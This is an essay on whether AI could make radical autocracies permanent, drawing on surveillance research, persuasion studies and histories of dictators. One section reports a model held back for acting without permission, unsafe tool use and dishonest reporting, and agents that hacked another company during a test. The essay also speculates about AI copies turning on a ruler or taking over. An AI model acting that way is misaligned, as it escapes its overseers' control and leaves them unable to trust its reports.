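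Repression may even help a country's technology. In *AI-tocracy*, an economic study of facial recognition in China, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked at companies that won their first police contract in a place with recent unrest. Two years later, these firms had produced about ten more software products than would otherwise have been expected, an increase of 49 per cent. Many of the new products were for commercial customers. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Police forces paid for the software and probably helped the firms improve it by letting them work with government data. The finding is weak evidence about fields such as drug research or farming, because it covers one industry, in which spying on citizens produces the data that developers need.

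Competition between states could also push them to remove people from government sooner. Kulveit and colleagues expect that once machines are faster and cheaper than human officials and officers, states that keep the humans will lose ground to states that replace them. A ruler who distrusted AI might adopt it anyway because he feared his neighbours more. Competition would then weaken several of the other pressures to moderate, while remaining one itself.

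A regime can also protect itself from rivals without keeping up with them. North Korea is far poorer than South Korea, but its nuclear weapons make invading it very dangerous. If AI strengthened defence more than attack, more governments could survive without keeping up with their rivals. If it favoured attack, especially hacking, a ruler guarded by machines would have to worry that a foreign power might take control of them. Nobody can yet say which is more likely.

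### Cameras and protests

The best early evidence on AI and political control comes from China. Beraja and colleagues combined records of protests and other unrest with local police forces' facial-recognition contracts. The records covered 9,267 incidents from 2014 to 2020, according to MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges*. Police bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest, and usually more high-resolution cameras as well.

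Testing whether the technology worked was harder. Police buy most of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, because some conditions make people more likely to gather in the street, particularly on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. They checked whether the same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI.

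An increase of one standard deviation (a standard measure of how much places differ) in the police's stock of facial-recognition AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter. When police had both the software and more cameras, a similar increase cut it by about half. AI bought by other parts of local government had no clear effect, which suggests that the result does not just reflect richer or better-run cities. The basic estimate is fairly uncertain and not statistically significant by the usual test, but it becomes less uncertain once the comparison accounts for differences in population.

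A year after buying the software, police forces were also hiring fewer people, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small example of machines replacing some of the people who carry out repression, though someone still has to read the results and make the arrest. Beraja and colleagues also warn that China does not owe most of its political stability to AI.

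Protests can become less common without the regime becoming milder or its citizens more loyal. The political scientist Xu Xu reported in 2021 that Chinese local governments with more digital surveillance arrested more political activists and provided fewer public services. When officials can identify the few people likely to organise, they have less reason to keep everyone else content.

Surveillance could therefore help a regime survive after people stop believing in it. If the police find the one person who would have started the chain of protest in Kuran's model, the others stay at home, however much they dislike the government. The greengrocer in Havel's essay could go on displaying his slogan for the rest of his life without believing it.

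### Making people believe

A ruler who wanted zeal as well as obedience would have to change minds. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well AI can do this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with AI models. Training a model to persuade could make it about 50 per cent more effective. The most persuasive models tended to make a great many factual claims, and more of those claims were false. In a follow-up a month later, roughly two-fifths of the change in opinion remained.

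That effect is long-lasting for such a short conversation, and a state could arrange many of them, beginning in childhood. But the participants were giving their views on policies. Nobody asked them to risk their lives for a doctrine, and they had no particular reason to distrust the model. Soviet citizens heard official arguments from nursery school onwards, and many learned to repeat them without listening. A patient AI teacher would be more persuasive than a bored official, but pupils who knew that the teacher reported to the police would soon learn to give the expected answers, whether or not they believed them.

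AI might be more useful for choosing officials than for converting them, because it might give a party the reliable test of belief that Mao lacked. Suppose 20 of every 100 applicants are believers and the rest are careerists, and a test passes 90 per cent of the believers and 10 per cent of the careerists. It would pass 18 believers and 8 careerists, so 69 per cent of the new officials would be believers. No such test exists, and applicants would have good reason to learn how to fool it. But if one worked even half as well, loss of belief and the arrival of new generations would change a ruling party much more slowly.

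### Rulers misled by their own machines

AI might also make autocrats more likely to fail. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that all governments need feedback about whether their policies work. Democracies get it from elections, a free press and open complaint. Autocrats suppress most of these, so machine learning seems to them a safe way to learn what people want.

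Farrell and colleagues think this is a trap. The ruler's ideology influences which data his officials collect and the goals they give the system, so the results tend to confirm what he already believed. If police train a program on past arrests, for example, it will direct them to the groups they already suspected, and the new arrests will seem to prove it right. In a democracy, the people harmed by such a program can at least object in public.

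One of their examples is online censorship. Researchers suggested in 2013 that China left many complaints up for a while because the leadership could learn from them what was going wrong. Software that removed every complaint immediately would make the internet look calmer but leave the leaders worse informed. Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which relied on large amounts of data, ran into a related problem. Some officials met their targets by moving poor villagers into city flats, where the villagers became poor again. Xi later questioned the use of uniform numerical targets.

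The essay is from September 2022, before chatbots became widely used, and is mainly about software that sorts people and makes predictions from past data. Current AI can look for contradictions across thousands of reports and use evidence that officials can't easily fake. The economist Luis Martínez (2022) compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of countries' lights at night, and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. A ruler today could also use satellites to check the size of a harvest, whereas Mao had to rely on officials in 1958.

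An AI adviser could give a dictator accurate information, but he would still have to want it. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a mathematical model of how dictators lose touch with reality. Repression makes a dictator safer for now, but it also means he would suffer more if he lost power. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, and his decisions get worse. An AI adviser could weaken this trade-off by being both loyal and competent. But a ruler who punishes people for bringing bad news may also demand an AI that withholds it, and its developers would have good reason to comply.

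Poor information can make a radical policy last longer or end sooner. A deluded ruler won't notice that he needs to moderate, so he may prolong a ruinous policy, as Mao did in the Great Leap Forward. He is also more likely to start a war he can't win, which could bring down his regime. If Farrell and colleagues are right, AI could make some regimes less likely to moderate and more likely to collapse.

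### Whether the machines would obey

All of this assumes that AI does what the ruler wants, which developers can't yet guarantee. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that, in internal tests, the model went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe, and was not always honest about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell slightly short of the company's standard for "staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

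Other models had caused more damage. Mint reports that earlier that summer, hundreds of OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, when they were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. A dictator might not mind if his police software went too far, but he would mind if it hid what it was doing, because he would be as badly informed as he was by officials who lied about the harvest, and he would have fewer people left to warn him.

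One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it completely, because he couldn't easily use people to control it while he did so. If the AI had its own aims, it would be in an ideal position to take over. A ruler who replaces his army with AI runs the same risk. Copies of the same model could all turn on him at the same time, whereas human soldiers usually mutiny one unit at a time.

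This gives a ruler reason to be cautious, but he may not be. OpenAI held back one model because it fell short of the company's own standard, but a ruler who feared a coup next month might accept a much higher risk. Developers may also learn in time to make AI reliably obedient. Although companies train many of their models to refuse harmful requests, a ruler could have his own trained without those limits.

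Disobedience by AI systems would not count as moderation either. If they took power from a tyrant, his regime would have collapsed, as the Khmer Rouge's did, and people would not necessarily be better off under whatever replaced it.

### What small yearly chances add up to

AI could weaken most of these pressures but is unlikely to remove them all. An invented example shows how much the remaining pressures would matter. Suppose a radical regime has a 3 per cent chance of moderating in any year. The ruler's death or removal contributes 1 percentage point, officials' wish for safety 0.5, their wish for comfort 0.4, economic need 0.4, foreign rivals 0.3, and loss of belief and the change of generations 0.2 each.

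If such regimes have the same chance *p* of changing each year, the share still unchanged after *t* years is (1 − *p*) to the power *t*. At 3 per cent a year, the share after fifty years is 0.97 to the power 50, or 22 per cent.

| Pressures that remain | Yearly chance of cooling | Unchanged after 50 years | Unchanged after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3% | 22% | 1 in 17 trillion |
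| All except the ruler's death or removal | 2% | 36% | 1 in 600 million |
| Only the ruler's death or removal | 1% | 61% | 1 in 23,000 |
| A small remainder | 0.1% | 95% | 37% |
| Almost nothing | 0.001% | 99.95% | 99% |

Technology that cut the yearly chance of moderation from 3 per cent to 0.1 per cent would be a disaster for anyone living under such a regime. The regime would have a 95 per cent chance of being just as radical 50 years later, though it would still probably moderate within a thousand years. To have a 95 per cent chance of staying unchanged that long, its yearly chance of moderation would have to be about 1 in 20,000. Permanence requires that chance to be almost zero, so one neglected weakness, such as the engineers or an undiscovered fault in the machines, could prevent it.

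The table leaves out the risk that a regime falls. Levitsky and Way's revolutionary regimes had about a 1.1 per cent chance of falling in a typical year. If AI cut the chance of moderating to 0.1 per cent a year but left the risk of falling unchanged, only about 55 per cent of regimes would still be in power and unchanged after fifty years.

Adding the pressures together also oversimplifies how they work. Frightened officials and a ruined economy did little to moderate Stalin's and Mao's regimes while the two men lived, but a great deal after they died. If the other pressures mostly take effect only once the ruler is gone, keeping him alive would remove more than the single point assigned to it in this example. The chance of moderation also varies from year to year, and was far higher in 1953, when Stalin died, than in 1937.

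Uncertainty about whether the technology would work makes very long survival more likely than the average yearly risk suggests. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that it works almost perfectly, leaving a 0.001 per cent risk each year that the regime changes, and a 50 per cent chance that it mostly fails, leaving a 2 per cent risk. The regime then has an almost 50 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years unchanged, because it would very probably last if the technology worked. Calculating from the average yearly risk of about 1 per cent would wrongly put that chance at 1 in 23,000. A rough estimate of how much AI would weaken each pressure is enough for a fifty-year forecast, but a thousand-year forecast depends almost entirely on the chance that AI would remove nearly all the pressure.

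## Whether a ruler who never has to leave would grow milder

If AI removed nearly all outside pressure on a regime, the regime's conduct would depend mostly on what its ruler wanted. In a 2026 online debate about advanced AI, one participant argued that this should worry people less than it does, because a ruler with complete power and no fear of losing it would probably become kinder over the decades.

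The optimist starts with why past rulers were cruel. Many were afraid. A king who lost his throne could expect prison or death, often along with his family, so he had reason to kill possible rivals early. Others were greedy. Russian nobles lived off their serfs' labour, and treating the serfs better would have cost them money. Ignorance also caused a great deal of harm. In 1959 the party chief of Ryazan, a region south-east of Moscow, promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat deliveries within a year. He reached the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, which ruined the region's farms, and he apparently killed himself after the fraud came out.

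A ruler served by an obedient AI far more capable than any human would have no rivals to fear. He could make all his subjects rich while giving up almost nothing himself, and he could get a true answer to any question. The optimist expects his values to improve as well. He would have little reason to fix his present opinions permanently, since that would limit his own freedom. He would hear people call him a tyrant, ask his AI whether they had a point, and over decades or centuries settle on more consistent and more generous views. The optimist also thinks that most people wish others at least slightly more good than harm, and that this is enough to make a ruler generous when generosity requires no sacrifice.

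He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent. He gives a very bad outcome a 1 to 10 per cent chance, mainly because the ruler might be a sadist or a psychopath. He admits that the psychological evidence is indirect and that he is very uncertain. He would prefer that nobody built such an AI yet, and he defends a single ruler mainly because he thinks giving everyone an AI that can invent new weapons would be more dangerous.

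The estimate of very bad outcomes depends heavily on who wins that kind of power. The optimist guesses that fewer than one person in a hundred is truly sadistic towards most others, but accepts that such people are over-represented at the top. If they make up 1 per cent of the population and each is ten times as likely as anyone else to end up in control, they would be about 9 per cent of the winners. If each is thirty times as likely, the share would be 23 per cent, well outside his range.

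### An adviser that tells the truth

His opponent in the debate replied that the less rulers have had to answer to people, the worse they have usually treated them. Leopold II was a fairly harmless constitutional king in Belgium while his agents terrorised the population of the Congo, which he owned personally. The opponent also doubted that a ruler would accept an AI that questioned him.

The ruler's memory of having asked for flattery seems a weak safeguard, though optimists rely on it when they argue that a very capable AI would flatter him only if he asked. The Soviet census of January 1937 counted about 162 million people, millions fewer than Stalin had led everyone to expect, partly because of the famine. His government annulled the results, and the police arrested the leading statisticians and shot several of them. Stalin still announced a higher figure in 1939, knowing what he had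 done to get it.

An ideologue might also keep his doctrine after listening to an honest adviser. Some researchers hope to build AI that acts on what a person would want if he knew more and had thought longer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that this would often fail with fanatics, since many of them want to become more devout and unwavering and see changing their minds as betrayal. Its example is a theocratic leader who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after overseeing thousands of executions. To enlighten him, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. If it cared about his happiness, it might instead spare him the truth and change the world to match his beliefs.

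Some people who are not fanatics also put other things ahead of evidence. The same essay cites research in which about a fifth of people in Western societies did not think their beliefs should depend on evidence. So the optimist probably overestimates how often a ruler with centuries to spare would use the time to examine his opinions.

More time helps less than it seems to, because a ruler can also make an irreversible mistake. Suppose each year he has a 2 per cent chance of a lasting change for the better and a 1 per cent chance of ordering his AI to prevent any further change to his doctrine. The chance that the improvement comes first is 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 67 per cent. A longer reign makes it more likely that one of the two will happen, but it does not raise that 67 per cent. For a committed ideologue, the yearly chances might be 0.5 per cent and 5 per cent, in which case the improvement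 would come first only about 9 per cent of the time.

### Hitler, who was safer than Stalin

No ruler has ever been as secure as the optimist describes, so history can test only a weaker claim, that rulers become milder as they become safer. Stalin and Mao did much of their worst after beating their main rivals, though Stalin still believed he was in danger. The historian Ian Kershaw (1993) argues in *Working Towards the Führer* that Hitler's position was more secure than Stalin's, which makes Hitler a harder case for the optimist. Stalin led one faction of a party whose doctrine existed without him, so someone else could claim to be the better Leninist. Nazi doctrine was whatever Hitler wanted, and nobody could rise in the party by opposing him. Hitler thought Stalin must be mad to purge his own followers, and he kept on old comrades whom almost everyone else disliked.

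By 1938 no institution in Germany could restrain Hitler, and his government then became far more murderous. The German historian Hans Mommsen introduced the term "cumulative radicalisation" for this process in a 1976 encyclopedia article. Kershaw (1995), in *The concept of "cumulative radicalisation"*, explains it as forces inside the regime pushing one another into ever more extreme measures, until the leaders could no longer retreat or make a compromise peace.

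The process did not need a stream of orders from Hitler, who set broad aims, such as removing the Jews from Germany, and let rival offices fight over how to achieve them. He disliked reading documents, and at his mountain house he rarely left his room before two in the afternoon. In October 1938 Hans Lammers, the official who linked him to the ministries, was begging for an appointment after more than six weeks without a proper one. In 1934 an agriculture official, Werner Willikens, had told colleagues not to wait for instructions but to "work towards the Führer". An official who proposed something harsher than his rivals could say he was serving Hitler's aims, but he might seem to be obstructing them if he urged restraint.

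The Nazi killing of disabled people began early in 1939, when Hitler's private office showed him a letter from a father who wanted doctors to end his disabled child's life. Hitler agreed, and his staff and sympathetic doctors built this into a programme that killed more than 70,000 adult patients in two years. He authorised it in writing with a few lines on his own notepaper. He halted the gassings in August 1941 after Catholic protests, although doctors went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. Even Hitler made a partial concession when he needed the public's support for a war, and a ruler guarded by machines would not need that support.

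Mommsen thought this way of governing would eventually destroy the regime. *Cumulative radicalisation and progressive self-destruction as structural determinants of the Nazi dictatorship* (Mommsen, 2012) describes how new party-controlled agencies got quick results but broke up the ordinary administration. Officials then brought methods from the occupied countries back into Germany. Mommsen has acknowledged that other historians attacked this approach. The usual complaint is that it understates the importance of Hitler's own decisions. Goebbels's diaries, for example, show that Hitler approved the most radical measures of the November 1938 pogrom. But the two accounts are compatible, because subordinates can compete to please a leader who also makes terrible decisions.

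Kershaw doubts that Nazism could have settled down as the Soviet Union did after Stalin. The Nazi regime had no procedure for choosing a successor, and its aims of racial purity and endless conquest had no natural stopping point. The optimist could reply that Hitler was not secure, since he was fighting most of the world by 1941. Kershaw would answer that war was the core of the Nazi programme and that Hitler could not have put it off. This weakens the optimist's case that a ruler without enemies would grow milder, because an ideologue can create his own enemies.

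A ruler who replaced his officials with AI might escape this competition or reproduce it. If several systems tried to guess what he wanted from a few vague remarks, and he rewarded the most enthusiastic guess, they could push each other towards extremes too. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that a sycophantic AI serving a religious ruler might build a hell because his scriptures describe one.

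A ruler who expected to live for ever might be more patient, and that patience could save many lives. Hitler told his commanders in August 1939 that everything depended on him and that a criminal or a lunatic could kill him at any time, and he gave this as a reason not to delay the war. Mao launched the Cultural Revolution partly because he was thinking about what would follow his death.

### Castro, Franco and Tito

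Kershaw contrasts Nazism with the "staid authoritarianism" of Francisco Franco, who led Spain from the civil war of the 1930s until he died in 1975 at 82. Franco is one of the best candidates for a dictator who mellowed in office. His courts executed tens of thousands of people after the civil war, and Spain held about 270,000 prisoners at the end of 1939. By the end of 1945 it held fewer than 60,000. By the 1960s political executions were rare, and millions of foreign tourists were visiting the country.

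The biggest changes came when Franco needed something. He emptied the prisons while the Allies, who might have removed him, were winning the Second World War, and by then most of his enemies were dead, jailed or abroad. In 1959, when Spain had almost run out of foreign currency, his finance minister, Mariano Navarro Rubio, persuaded him to open up the economy even though he distrusted free trade. The best evidence that a ruler who never has to leave grows milder is a press law of 1966, which ended routine advance censorship at a time when Franco had little to fear.

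Franco's beliefs seem to have changed much less than his policies. In September 1975, after a series of attacks by armed groups, his government shot five militants despite an appeal from the Pope. A few days later, in his last public speech, he blamed the foreign protests on a conspiracy of Freemasons and leftists, much as he might have done in 1940.

Josip Broz Tito ruled Yugoslavia from 1945 until he died in 1980, aged 87. His forces killed tens of thousands of prisoners at the end of the Second World War. After Stalin expelled him from the communist bloc in 1948, Tito at first became harsher. He collectivised farms faster and sent suspected supporters of Stalin to a prison island, Goli Otok, which held about 13,000 people over the years. But the Soviet bloc had cut off trade, and harvests were poor. Tito turned to the United States for aid, gave factory workers a formal say in management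 in 1950, and let peasants leave the collective farms in 1953.

By the mid-1960s Yugoslavs could travel and work in the West, and in 1966 Tito dismissed his feared security chief, Aleksandar Ranković. Tito had no serious rival by then, so this too is evidence that secure rulers grow milder, though letting people work abroad also reduced unemployment at home. But in 1971 and 1972, when he was about 80, he purged popular reformers from the party leaderships of Croatia and Serbia. The constitution of 1974 let him stay president for life.

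Fidel Castro's record gives the least support to the idea that security makes a ruler milder. He allowed farmers' markets in 1980 and closed them in 1986, complaining that traders were getting rich. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Cuba lost its main source of aid and its economy shrank by about a third. In 1993 and 1994 Castro legalised the dollar and some private work and brought the markets back. Once cheap Venezuelan oil had eased the crisis, he stopped shops from accepting dollars and cut the number of licences for private work. In 2003, 44 years after he took power, his courts jailed 75 dissidents and had three men shot for hijacking a ferry.

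Castro's most striking change of heart came after illness forced him to hand power to his brother. In 2010, at 84, he accepted responsibility for the persecution of gay Cubans in the 1960s, when the army put many of them in labour camps. He also told an American journalist that the Cuban model no longer worked even for Cuba, though he later said people had misread the remark. He may have needed rest and time to think, as an optimist would expect, or he may have found it easier to admit mistakes once he was no longer responsible for correcting them. A ruler who never left would get the rest and time to think, but would still be responsible for correcting any mistakes he admitted.

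Each of these men made most of his large concessions when he was short of money or facing a powerful enemy, and each could still be harsh when he was old and well established. These are only three cases, and all three men depended on foreign trade and human soldiers. But they suggest that the pressures AI might remove did more to moderate long-serving rulers than security in power did.

### Power and age in the laboratory

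Psychologists have studied power mostly by giving volunteers a little of it for an hour. Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked people to recall a time when they had power over someone and then to draw an E on their own foreheads. They were more likely than others to draw the letter so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else, which suggested that power makes people worse at seeing other points of view. But Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated the test at twenty universities and found no such effect.

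Some better evidence supports the optimistic view that a secure ruler would grow milder. In five experiments by Maner and Mead (2010), most leaders acted in their group's interest. The exceptions were leaders who badly wanted to dominate and might lose their position. They withheld useful information and shut out the most skilled member of the group, who could have replaced them.

Bendahan and colleagues (2015) found the opposite in a game played for real money. Leaders decided how much to pay themselves and their followers, and nobody could overrule them. Those with more followers and more options were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. People who had scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not keep them from corruption as the game went on. The game resembles the optimist's situation because the leaders were perfectly safe. It differs in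 that the followers lost only small sums and each leader could gain by cheating them, while a ruler who already owned everything would gain nothing.

People seem to become more generous as they get older. Sparrow and colleagues (2021) combined sixteen studies and found that older adults gave more to others than younger ones did. Political opinions seem to change less with age. Peterson, Smith and Hibbing (2020) used surveys that followed Americans from 1965, when they were finishing school, to 1997, and found that their political attitudes were remarkably stable.

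People may also mellow in old age partly because they expect to die. Laura Carstensen, a psychologist at Stanford, argues that people who think their time is short care more about close relationships and less about status and new opportunities. Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999) asked older people to imagine that a medical advance would give them another twenty healthy years, and their usual preference for spending time with familiar people disappeared. The experiment measured whom people chose to spend time with rather than how kind they were, but a ruler who stopped ageing might never acquire the attitudes that make some old people gentler.

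### Would greed be better than zeal?

A ruler who did not grow kinder might still lose interest in his doctrine and start to care mainly about his own comfort and safety. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives reasons to prefer such a ruler to a fanatic. It counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of deliberate mass killing since 1800, the exceptions being Leopold's Congo and the First World War. The count relies on debatable judgements about motive, and the starting date favours the conclusion because it leaves out most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed more than 15 million people, mainly for profit.

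A self-interested ruler also has no reason to punish people for beliefs that don't threaten him. Some ideologues do have a reason, and the essay's survey of six countries suggests that the wish to punish is common. Depending on the country, between 11 and 25 per cent of respondents said that people should create a hell if none existed, that the worst people should suffer unbearable pain for ever, and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves it. These were answers to a strange hypothetical question in an online survey, and many other participants contradicted themselves. Probably few people would act on such views, but a single ruler with powerful AI would not need many people to agree with him.

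People can also bargain with a ruler who wants wealth and safety. In February 1986, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines both faced uprisings and left for exile on American aircraft. An ideologue might have fought on. But such a bargain needs an outside power that can offer the ruler something, and a ruler who controlled the world would already have anything it could offer.

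Leopold's Congo shows how cruel self-interest can be when cruelty is profitable. Demand for rubber rose in the 1890s with the spread of bicycle tyres, but collecting wild rubber was slow and painful. Leopold's agents set quotas for each village and held women hostage until the men met the quotas. Officers told their African soldiers to bring back a severed hand for every bullet they used, to prove they had not wasted it on hunting, and soldiers sometimes made up a shortfall by cutting hands from living people. Estimates of the deaths range from about one million to more than ten million, because nobody had counted the population beforehand. Leopold never visited the Congo. He gave it up in 1908, after British and American campaigners had embarrassed the Belgian parliament into taking it over.

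If machines did all the work, no ruler would need forced labour, so the optimist is probably right that this horror would not return. But people can also suffer when someone wants what they have and has no use for them. In 1838 the American army drove about 16,000 Cherokee from their homes in the south-east to make room for settlers and gold miners, and several thousand died. A self-interested ruler might similarly want his subjects' land for power stations and computers. The essay on fanaticism suggests that selfish desires are easier to satisfy than moral ones, so he might take what he wanted and still leave plenty for everyone else. That is less likely if he has rivals, because he might spend every spare resource on defence.

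Greed therefore seems the safer motive in a ruler, especially compared with a doctrine that calls for enemies. A greedy ruler might let his subjects live comfortably as long as he had to give up little for it. But they would have no way to make him continue, and if he could not die or lose power, there would never be a successor who might give them one.
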